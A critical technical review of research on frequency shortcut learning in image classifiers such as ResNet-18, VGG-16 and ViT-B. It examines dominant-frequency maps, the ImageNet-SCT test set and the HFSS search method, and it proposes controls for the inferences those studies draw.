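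Their results with larger and smaller maps help separate the two explanations. A single ranking produces the maps of all sizes, so the top-10% map contains the top-5% map, which contains the top-1% map. If a small set of frequencies were enough to trigger a class label regardless of the rest, adding frequencies should not remove the label. Each cell below gives how many of the 50 pictures of the class receive the label, then how many of the 450 other pictures do.

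| Network and class | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 19 and 37 | 40 and 53 | 45 and 52 |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 20 and 66 | 27 and 85 | 42 and 104 |
| Stylised ResNet-18, Siamese cat | 44 and 189 | 49 and 246 | 44 and 47 |
| Stylised ResNet-18, ox | 37 and 181 | 3 and 23 | 47 and 174 |
| VGG-16, ox | 38 and 160 | 11 and 67 | 5 and 51 |

The zebra and container-ship results for the ordinary ResNet-18 are fairly stable. The stylised network's false positives for "Siamese cat" fall from 246 to 47 when the map doubles in size, so the extra frequencies usually override that label. Its "ox" label almost disappears at 5% of the frequencies and returns at 10%. VGG-16 labels 38 of 50 oxen correctly at 1% but only 5 at 10%. The 1% results for oxen, which Wang and colleagues list as shortcuts, look more like artefacts of the filter because the ox results change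 so much with the size of the map.

In a few cases, a network gives a class's label to images of that class no more often than to other images. With the top-1% hummingbird map, for example, the stylised network labels 22% of hummingbirds and 24% of other images as hummingbirds.

Three controls would go a long way towards deciding between the explanations:

- Count the "zebra" labels under the other nine classes' maps. If the frog map produces as many as the zebra map, "zebra" is a default. Wang and colleagues had run every picture through every map, so this needs only the labels they already had.
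- Use random masks with the same number of frequencies at each distance from the centre, and about the same energy.
- Move the frequencies in the zebra map from a zebra picture into an otherwise intact picture of a frog. If the network then answers "zebra", those frequencies do trigger the class in a picture with its other frequencies still in place. The opposite transplant, from frog to zebra, would show whether the network needs them.

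The paper reports no dominant-frequency maps for individual classes. Its closest result is an example with three pictures. The network labels a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence and misclassifies a horse, as a zebra with low confidence according to the text but as an ox according to the caption. When the researchers blend the two pictures, the network's confidence in "zebra" rises. They conclude that it relies on texture and ignores nearly all shape information. If the confidence rose only relative to the horse picture, the stripes explain the increase. If it also rose above the level for the clothes alone, the horse's shape must have helped, which would count against their conclusion.

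### Other networks and training methods

Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other CNNs and with two standard methods of altering training images, AutoAugment and AugMix. Each CNN has its own top-5% maps. The cells again show the number of correct labels out of 50 and false ones out of 450.

| Network | Accuracy, unfiltered | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
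| ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 40 and 53 | 27 and 85 | 40 and 16 | 4 and 2 |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 86.2% | 13 and 4 | 9 and 28 | 11 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 90.4% | 8 and 3 | 44 and 110 | 17 and 12 | 4 and 3 |
| ResNet-18, stylised | 91.6% | 3 and 1 | 3 and 28 | 49 and 246 | 23 and 57 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 8 and 22 | 35 and 103 | 21 and 18 | 27 and 99 |
| VGG-16 | 91.2% | 3 and 24 | 35 and 189 | 33 and 20 | 9 and 6 |

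They conclude that neither a larger network nor altered training images reliably prevent shortcuts. The larger network, ResNet-50, doesn't have the zebra shortcut but has a new one for airliners. Training with AugMix removes the zebra shortcut but strengthens the one for container ships. AutoAugment weakens both, but the network trained with it is also less accurate on unfiltered images.

These comparisons are less controlled than the ones earlier researchers made with a fixed filter. Each network has its own maps, so two networks in the same column classify pictures that were filtered differently. A change in the counts may come from the network, the map, or chance in training.

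Their test of a vision transformer, ViT-B, avoids part of this problem because they gave it the pictures filtered with the stylised ResNet-18's maps. ViT-B labelled 41 of 50 Siamese cats correctly and gave the same label to 99 other pictures. For container ships, the counts were 46 and 111. They infer that ViT-B can exploit the shortcuts the stylised ResNet-18 learned, and therefore that shortcuts come from the data and transfer between networks.

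A transferred shortcut is a reasonable explanation for Siamese cats, but it can't explain the result for container ships, because the stylised ResNet-18 had no such shortcut to transfer. It recognised only 3 of the 50 ships with the same map. ViT-B must have used information in the filtered images that the ResNet-18 did not.

"Container ship" is also the most frequent label under this test, with high counts in ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16, the AugMix network and ViT-B. The shape of the maps may be one reason. According to Wang and colleagues, container-ship pictures have more energy than the others at the frequencies of horizontal and vertical lines, and the maps tend to keep those frequencies. Filtering may turn almost any photograph into a grid of horizontal and vertical stripes that looks a bit like stacked containers. The network would then be responding to a feature that is typical of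 container ships but that the mask brings out in other pictures.

### From zebras to horses

Wang and colleagues collected ImageNet-SCT ("ShortCut Tests") to test whether shortcuts learned from one set of photographs help or hurt on different pictures. It has 700 pictures in ten classes and seven styles, including paintings, sketches, sculptures and toys. Each class corresponds to one in ImageNet-10. Horses stand in for zebras, so the correct answer for a horse is "zebra". Because horses have the shape of zebras but no stripes, a network that relies on stripes should misclassify them. Tabby cats stand in for Siamese cats, which have the same shape, and fishing vessels stand in for container ships, which have similar textures.

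The table gives the number of pictures, out of 70, that received the corresponding label, without any filtering:

| Network | Average over the ten classes | Horse | Tabby cat | Fishing vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.7 | 2 | 19 | 30 |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 29.6 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 27.7 | 2 | 19 | 29 |
| ResNet-18, stylised | 34.1 | 0 | 33 | 45 |
| ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 4 | 14 | 31 |
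| VGG-16 | 29.7 | 2 | 21 | 37 |

(For tabby cats and the stylised network, the paper prints a rate of 0.4914, which no whole number out of 70 produces. The printed average fits 33 pictures, or 0.4714.)

The horse result doesn't match which networks had the zebra shortcut. VGG-16 and the stylised ResNet-18 had no such shortcut by the paper's own criterion, but they did as badly as the ordinary ResNet-18, which had one. Stripes are also a good way to tell a zebra from the other nine classes, and even from a horse. Whether a network should call a horse a zebra depends on what it is meant to learn, and nothing in its training pictures would have suggested it.

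Wang and colleagues predicted the opposite for tabby cats and fishing vessels. These pictures still contain the shortcut features, so the networks should do well on them and falsely appear to generalise. Wang and colleagues report above-average results for both classes. Fishing vessels beat the average in five of the six networks, but tabby cats fall below it in all six, or in five if the misprinted rate is read as printed. The prediction fails for the class with the strongest evidence of a shape shortcut.

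They also filtered the new pictures with the old maps. The stylised network then labelled 65 of 70 tabby cats "Siamese cat", along with 469 of the 630 other pictures. With the container-ship map, ResNet-18 applied the label "container ship" to 15 of 70 fishing vessels (21%) and 214 of the 630 other pictures (34%), so the label was now less common on fishing vessels than on the rest. A default answer, or a mask that makes everything look like containers, explains this more naturally than a texture that container ships and fishing vessels share.

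ResNet-18 did best on fire trucks, which stand in for trailer trucks, with 43 of 70 correct. Wang and colleagues cite this as an example of good generalisation without a shortcut. One class isn't enough to establish that link, especially as fire trucks resemble trailer trucks more than horses resemble zebras.

### The earlier algorithm and DFM-X

The 2023 method replaced one that the same group had presented at a workshop the year before. In *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2022) also looked for shortcuts by removing frequencies, and found that the shortcuts often corresponded to textures. Their algorithm removed frequencies one after another. If removing a frequency raised the loss by more than a set threshold, the algorithm restored it; otherwise the frequency stayed out for the rest of the procedure.

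In 2023 the group criticised this algorithm because its result depends heavily on the order in which it removes frequencies. That is a real fault, but the older method has the advantage of testing each frequency against those that are left, so it searches for a set that works on its own. If two frequencies carry the same information and the algorithm has removed one, deleting the other raises the loss, so the algorithm keeps it. The order only determines which of the two remains. The ranking, however, can produce a map like the wagon's, with which the network recognises nothing.

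The group used the older algorithm again for a training method. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, computed a map for each CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, and required that the network's performance on a class with only its dominant frequencies stay within 30% of normal. While training new networks, they filtered a random share of the pictures with the map of a *different* class:

$$\hat{x}^{\,i}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[\mathcal{F}[x^{\,i}]\odot \text{DFM}^{k}\big],\qquad i\ne k$$

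Here xⁱ is a picture of class i, DFMᵏ is the map of class k, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A picture of a truck might keep only the frequencies that mattered for cats, but its label is still "truck". The network therefore can't treat those frequencies as a sign of a cat, and the researchers hope it learns to use a wider range.

Filtering half of the training pictures this way left ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test pictures at about 92% and raised its accuracy on a corrupted version of the test set from 77.5% to 81.4%. AugMix alone reached 83.5%, and the two together reached 84.6%. The gain was larger for noise than for blur. Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 45.9%.

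These are useful gains, but Wang and colleagues don't compare the maps with random masks of the same size. In Yedla and Dubey's experiments, training on randomly filtered pictures had already made networks more tolerant of blur, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to shortcuts. Wang and colleagues also don't recompute the true and false positive rates after training, which would have shown whether the shortcuts were gone. The algorithm computes its maps on test pictures, so some information about the test set leaks into training, though probably too little to matter much.

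### Testing a suspected shortcut by retraining

In June 2026, Şirin and colleagues set a different standard of evidence for low-frequency shortcuts. They studied tasks where texture matters more than outline, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They transformed the images with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and deleted coefficients one diagonal row at a time. They count the lowest frequencies as a shortcut only if a normally trained network loses most of its accuracy when those frequencies are deleted from test images, and a network both trained and tested without them does better than one given all frequencies.

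On the texture tasks, removing some of the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 10%. On foggy images, where the fog mainly alters low frequencies, the gain was as much as 40%. On CIFAR-10 it was only 0.6%, not much more than the variation between training runs.

The second condition relies on a matched test, which avoids the main problem with the maps. If removing the low frequencies raises accuracy, they must have been interfering with learning, but the network did not necessarily use them as a shortcut. Şirin and colleagues associate low frequencies with shading and camera effects, and removing that variation might make training easier whether or not the original network had treated it as evidence for a class.

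A similar test could work for a single class. One could remove the zebra map's frequencies from all the ImageNet-10 pictures, train a new network on them, and count how many zebras and horses it recognises. If the shortcut kept the original network from learning the animal's shape, the new network should recognise more of the horses.

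## Searching for frequency shortcuts in ImageNet models

Deleting one frequency at a time is slow even for ten classes, and it tests each frequency with all the others still present. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, tested whole sets of frequencies on their own instead, with a method fast enough for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call it hierarchical frequency shortcut search (HFSS). For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, it works like this:

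1. Divide the grid of coefficients into 16 square patches, each 56 coefficients wide. Shifted copies of the grid supply further, overlapping patches.
2. Make 500 masks, each of which keeps a random 60% of the patches.
3. Apply every mask to a sample of training pictures, run the trained network on them, and record the average loss for each class.
4. For each class, keep the masks with the lowest loss.
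5. Cut the frequencies in one of the surviving masks into smaller patches, keep a random 60% of those, and score the new masks in the same way.

The patches shrink over six stages, from 56 coefficients wide to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2. Since each stage keeps 60% of what the last one left, the final masks hold 0.6⁶ of the spectrum, or about 5%. The best of them for each class becomes that class's dominant-frequency map. In symbols, the search looks for the mask M with the lowest

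$$\ell_c(M)=\frac{1}{|X^c|}\sum_{x\in X^c}\mathcal{L}\Big(f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}[M\odot\mathcal{F}[x]]\big),\,c\Big)$$

where X^c contains only pictures of class c.

The search tries 5,500 masks, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If the first stage keeps ten of the 16 patches, the second chooses 24 of 40 smaller ones. There are about 63 billion ways to do this, and the search samples 500 of them. Any patch left out of a surviving mask is also left out of every mask made from it, so the search can miss the best set of patches.

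One run on ResNet-18 took 220 hours, about nine days, on a single NVIDIA A40 GPU. Wang and colleagues estimate that single-frequency removal would have taken 8,500 hours, nearly a year. They extrapolated from ten classes, assuming that the time grows in proportion to the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, their method took half an hour, compared with seven and a half hours for single-frequency removal.

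### Classes with shortcuts in four models

The definition of a shortcut changed along with the method. In 2023, Wang and colleagues required a class to have both a high true positive rate (TPR) and a high false positive rate (FPR). The 2025 study requires only that the class's TPR on filtered test images pass a threshold, on the grounds that a high TPR shows the remaining frequencies are enough for correct classification.

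They applied the search to four networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B, and CCT, a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes pass each threshold. The last column uses maps from the third stage of the search, which keep about 22% of the frequencies.

| Network | TPR above 0.1 | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.5, with 22% of frequencies |
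|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 642 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 | 782 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 | 820 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 | 890 |

Strong shortcuts are rare even by this generous criterion. With 5% of the frequencies, ResNet-18 recognises more than half the pictures in only 22 classes, and at most a tenth in 657 classes. A class meets the lowest threshold if the model recognises at least six of its 50 test pictures.

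The last column shows a problem with the criterion. Wang and colleagues found that pictures filtered with the 22% maps looked almost the same as the originals, apart from some filtering artefacts. A network unsurprisingly still recognises such pictures, but the criterion counts most of the classes as having shortcuts.

Five per cent is also an arbitrary boundary. The network that Yin and colleagues trained on low-pass ImageNet pictures scored 70.8% with 4% of the coefficients. By the new criterion it would presumably have shortcuts for most classes, even though it can tell those classes apart. The 2023 study used the FPR to distinguish that case from a shortcut. Without the FPR, a network that is good at recognising objects from incomplete pictures looks like one that takes many shortcuts.

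### Accuracy on photographs, damaged pictures and artworks

At each threshold, Wang and colleagues compared the average accuracy of classes with and without shortcuts on unfiltered pictures from several test sets. Classes with shortcuts generally did better on these four:

- ImageNet's own test pictures.
- ImageNet-v2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected in the same way.
- ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths.
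- ImageNet pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple adversarial attack. It changes every pixel in a single step, here by up to 4/255, in the direction that raises the network's error.

Classes with shortcuts did worse than classes without them on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the ImageNet classes as cartoons, paintings, toys and other artistic renditions. The two groups had similar results on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings.

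Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts help when a test set preserves texture and hurt when it doesn't. They also suggest that relying on shortcuts can make a network more robust to adversarial noise, because the noise hardly changes textures.

The four positive results could also arise because some classes are easier than others. A network that recognises a class very reliably will tend to keep recognising it after filtering, added noise or a weak attack. Choosing classes by their accuracy on filtered images therefore selects easy classes, which would do well on all four sets even if no class had a shortcut.

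Easiness can't explain why the order reverses on renditions. A network that recognised these classes by their surface patterns would produce such a reversal, so this is the best evidence for Wang and colleagues' account. But the reversal depends on the size of the maps. With the 22% maps, classes with shortcuts did slightly better on both renditions and sketches at low thresholds. Wang and colleagues reply that accuracy on these classes still fell further between photographs and artworks, but that is partly because it started higher.

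They also compare CCT with ResNet-50, because the two are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures:

| | Classes with TPR above 0.5 | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33 | 80.1% | 74.17% | 48.85% |
| CCT | 142 | 80.57% | 74.81% | 57.73% |

CCT has the most shortcuts of the four networks and is also the most robust to the FGSM attack. Wang and colleagues infer that relying on particular frequencies may help a network, as long as it doesn't stop the network from learning other features.

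The comparison fits the opposite reading at least as well. Filtering damages a picture, and CCT handles damage better, as its lead of nearly nine points on ImageNet-C shows. The same tolerance would raise its TPR on filtered pictures and therefore its number of "shortcuts". Because the two networks differ in both design and training, comparing them can't show which of these is the cause.

### Comparison with the 2023 maps

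Wang and colleagues also ran the search on ImageNet-10, the ten-class subset from the earlier study, and on ImageNet-SCT, its companion set of related classes in artistic styles. The table shows the rates for ResNet-18 converted to numbers of pictures. Each class has 50 pictures in ImageNet-10 and 70 in ImageNet-SCT.

| ImageNet-10 class | Correct, 2023 map | Correct, searched map | ImageNet-SCT counterpart | Correct, unfiltered | Correct, searched map |
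|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 40 | 49 | Tabby cat | 19 | 62 |
| Ox | 1 | 45 | Holstein cow | 23 | 32 |
| Airliner | 4 | 44 | Military aircraft | 24 | 36 |
| Tailed frog | 7 | 39 | Tree frog | 28 | 61 |
| Container ship | 27 | 38 | Fishing vessel | 30 | 38 |
| Zebra | 40 | 35 | Horse | 2 | 17 |
| Hummingbird | 20 | 26 | Lorikeet | 31 | 41 |
| Trailer truck | 3 | 25 | Fire truck | 44 | 5 |
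| Golden retriever | 1 | 13 | Labrador retriever | 27 | 19 |
| Wagon | 0 | 0 | Car | 30 | 2 |

(Five of the unfiltered counts differ by one picture from those in the 2023 paper.)

Wang and colleagues call a shortcut strong if the TPR is at least 0.6, or 30 of 50 pictures. By this definition, the search finds six strong shortcuts, while the 2023 maps give two, for zebras and Siamese cats. The 2023 study's own definition also gave two, but for zebras and container ships, so the change of definition alone replaced container ships with Siamese cats.

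The number of ox pictures the network labels correctly rises from 1 with the old ranking to 45 with the search, so some sets of frequencies are enough for it to recognise almost every ox. The old ranking missed these sets because it tested frequencies one at a time. However, the search's zebra map does slightly worse than the old one, and neither method found a map with which the network recognises any wagons.

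The two studies also claim that a shortcut can give a false impression of generalisation when the same feature appears in a new test set. The 2025 paper supports this with unfiltered images of military aircraft, tree frogs and fishing vessels, which score close to or above the average for ImageNet-SCT. But the counterparts of the other three classes with strong shortcuts score below average, and all four classes without a strong shortcut score above it. The six classes with strong shortcuts average 21 correct images out of 70, compared with 33 for the other four. These averages agree better with the result on ImageNet-R, where shortcuts were associated with lower accuracy on renditions, although ten classes of unequal difficulty are weak evidence.

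### When filtering raises accuracy

Some of the highest scores exceed the network's scores on unfiltered pictures. ResNet-18 correctly labels 33 of the 50 unfiltered test pictures of mesh window screens, but 47 when only 5% of the frequencies are kept. Its TPR on tabby cats rises from 0.27 to 0.89, and TPR rises for seven of the ten ImageNet-SCT classes.

For ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, the average TPR of classes with shortcuts is higher on filtered images than on unfiltered ones at thresholds of 0.8 and above. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the networks rely mainly on the dominant frequencies for these classes, which keeps them from learning more meaningful features.

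Very few classes support that inference. In the main run, three pass the 0.8 threshold for ResNet-18 and one each for ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The comparison is also uneven, because the threshold guarantees that these classes score above 0.8 on filtered images but doesn't guarantee a high score on unfiltered ones.

The rise in accuracy after filtering is evidence against predominant reliance on the dominant frequencies. The unfiltered pictures of window screens contain these frequencies at the same strength. If those frequencies alone determined the answer, the network would have labelled about 47 unfiltered pictures correctly. It mislabelled at least 14 unfiltered pictures that it labelled correctly after filtering, so the other frequencies must have changed its answer.

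That could happen because the network has learned something reasonable about window screens. A photograph of a window screen often shows whatever is behind it, and a filter that suppresses the scene but keeps the mesh would make the picture easier to label. Alternatively, the filter may leave a mesh-like pattern on any photograph. The network would then also label frogs and trucks as window screens, much as the ResNet in Jain and colleagues' tests labeled partly blacked-out pictures "maze".

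Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many images of other things receive the label. Neither *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* nor its supplement reports these false positives.

### A filter chosen with the right answer

The TPR has a further weakness here. The researcher filters each image with the map of its correct class, so the filter itself can reveal that class. Suppose a network classifies every image filtered with the cat map as "cat" and every image filtered with the truck map as "truck". Its TPR is 100% for both classes, even though it can't distinguish cats from trucks under either map.

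On ImageNet-SCT, ResNet-18 labels 258 of the 700 unfiltered pictures correctly, and 313 when each picture is filtered with the map for its class. Deleting 95% of a picture's frequencies can't add information about what it shows. The filtering may have removed something that confused the network, such as the flat colours of a cartoon, or the choice of map may have given the network information about the picture's class.

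The search makes the second possibility more likely because it favors masks that produce a default answer. The loss ℓ_c is computed only on pictures of class c, so a mask that makes the network answer "Siamese cat" for every picture gets an excellent score for Siamese cats.

Suppose filtered images gave the network no useful information, and each mask pushed it towards one of ten labels at random. With 100 masks, the chance that none of them favours a given class would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The search would almost certainly report a perfect shortcut for all ten classes.

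Wang and colleagues choose their masks on training pictures and score them on test pictures. This protects against masks that suit only the training pictures, but not against a default answer, which carries over to new pictures.

The real results are less extreme than the imaginary ones. With 1,000 labels and the 2,000 masks of the last stage, random defaults would give about 86% of the classes a perfect score, but only one to three classes actually score above 0.9. The network also recognises no wagons with the wagon map, so a search can't produce every label. Default answers therefore can't fully explain the ImageNet results, but they could still explain many of the high scores on ImageNet-10, which has only ten labels.

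For tabby cats, the nearest published check is in the 2023 study, where the stylised ResNet-18 also labelled most of the other filtered pictures "Siamese cat". The ordinary ResNet-18 with the searched map may behave differently, and finding out would require measuring its own false positives.

ResNet-50 recognises 47 of 50 Siamese cats with its searched map, almost as many as ResNet-18, but with the same map its count of tabby cats rises only from 14 to 21 out of 70. The shortcut hardly carries over to tabby cats in ResNet-50, though it seems to do so well in ResNet-18. Some of the ResNet-50 figures are hard to believe. With the trailer-truck map it recognises 4 of 50 trailer trucks but 49 of 70 fire trucks, and with the wagon map 3 of 50 wagons but 36 of 70 cars. Either the maps suit the artworks far better than the photographs used in the search, or the table contains an error.

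The results also depend on the number of masks. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran searches with 70 to 15,000 masks, and the average TPR rose with the number of masks before levelling off. The shortest search found most of the weak shortcuts but missed strong ones, so counts of strong shortcuts from searches of different lengths aren't comparable. Counts can also differ by chance, since at least one of the three runs on ImageNet seems to have missed strong shortcuts in ResNet-18.

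Five repeated searches on CIFAR-10 also produced maps with different frequencies. For airplanes, the stripes in the filtered pictures ran in different directions from one search to the next. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts correspond to similar visual patterns rather than to a fixed set of frequencies. This variation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network depends on a small set of frequencies. If several different sets each lead to the answer "airplane", no single set is necessary. The searches would also vary in this way if stripes of almost any kind prompted that answer.

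The supplement does not compare the selected masks with random masks of the same size. Its chart of the search on ResNet-18 gives a rough idea of how much selection lowers the loss. In the last stage, the best loss, averaged over the 1,000 classes, falls from above 4 to about 3.4. Equal probabilities for all labels would give a loss of 6.9. The first masks of that stage are not a random control, because they come from the best masks of the previous stage.

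A more direct control would be to search for *wrong* labels, testing the same masks to find the one that makes the network label the most frogs "zebra". If the search reached a TPR of 0.7 for real zebras but could get only a few frogs labeled "zebra", the zebra map would have to depend on something in the zebra pictures. If it did about as well with frogs, the high TPR would be a product of the search. The networks' outputs from the original search would be enough for this control, if they were saved.

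### The link to texture bias

Wang and colleagues call frequency shortcut learning "an explicit cause" of the texture bias of ImageNet models. Their evidence is that the filtered images mostly retain textures, and that classes with shortcuts do worse on renditions, which lack those textures. In their example, the network recognises a dugong from the dominant frequencies alone, after artificial damage to the image, and under adversarial attack, but fails when an artist has drawn the animal in another style.

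A correlation between classes can't establish a cause, and here the cause could easily run the other way. A regular texture such as mesh or stripes concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, so a network that had learned, for whatever reason, to recognise zebras by their stripes would still recognise many of them from a small set of frequencies. The map would then be a consequence of the preference for texture, or just another description of it.

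The study also doesn't measure texture bias. To test the claim, one could give the networks pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and see whether they classify by texture more often for the classes with strong shortcuts. If the claim is right, CCT should be the most biased of the four networks, because it has by far the most such classes. A stronger test would be to prevent a network from learning the shortcuts and check whether it then classified by texture less often.

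Researchers disagree about whether such networks have a texture bias to explain, since Burgert and colleagues concluded that they depend mainly on local shape. In 2023 the Twente group described the shortcut for Siamese cats as based on shape, so frequency shortcuts and texture bias can't be quite the same thing.

CCT scores lower on filtered images than on whole ones even in its three classes with the strongest shortcuts, so Wang and colleagues accept that it also uses other information. They write that a strong shortcut need not be the only information a model uses. They apply this caveat to CCT, but it holds equally for the other three networks, which they also tested with the rest of the spectrum removed.

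### A stricter criterion in 2026

Şirin and colleagues build on both Twente studies, but they call frequencies a shortcut only if accuracy also rises when a network is trained and tested without them. Their networks for classifying galaxies and for classifying land use in satellite pictures both depend heavily on the lowest frequencies. Removing some of those frequencies from the training and test pictures lowered accuracy by about 1%, so they conclude that these frequencies are not a shortcut in either task.

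The same removal raised accuracy on artificially damaged versions of the pictures by 3% to 7%. Depending on a few frequencies can thus help on ordinary pictures but hurt on damaged ones. Wang and colleagues also found that the effect varied with the test set, but in their results the classes with shortcuts did better on damaged pictures.

Of the datasets Şirin and colleagues used, the most similar to ImageNet has 60 everyday categories photographed in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. They trained a ResNet-50 on some settings and tested it on another. Removing the lowest frequencies from all the images raised accuracy by up to 8%, which they attribute to the network no longer learning from backgrounds. The harmful features here were broad and smooth, unlike the textures that Wang and colleagues found in most of their maps.

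They also tested large pretrained encoders on photographs of ground surfaces, retraining only a final layer. Removing the lowest frequencies raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%, while DINOv3's stayed level at first and CLIP's fell sharply. They infer that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. But they did not retrain CLIP itself, so the unfamiliar look of the filtered photographs could explain some of the fall.

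Şirin and colleagues leave ImageNet itself to later work, so their results don't show whether window screens, or the other classes Wang and colleagues identified, would pass the retraining test.
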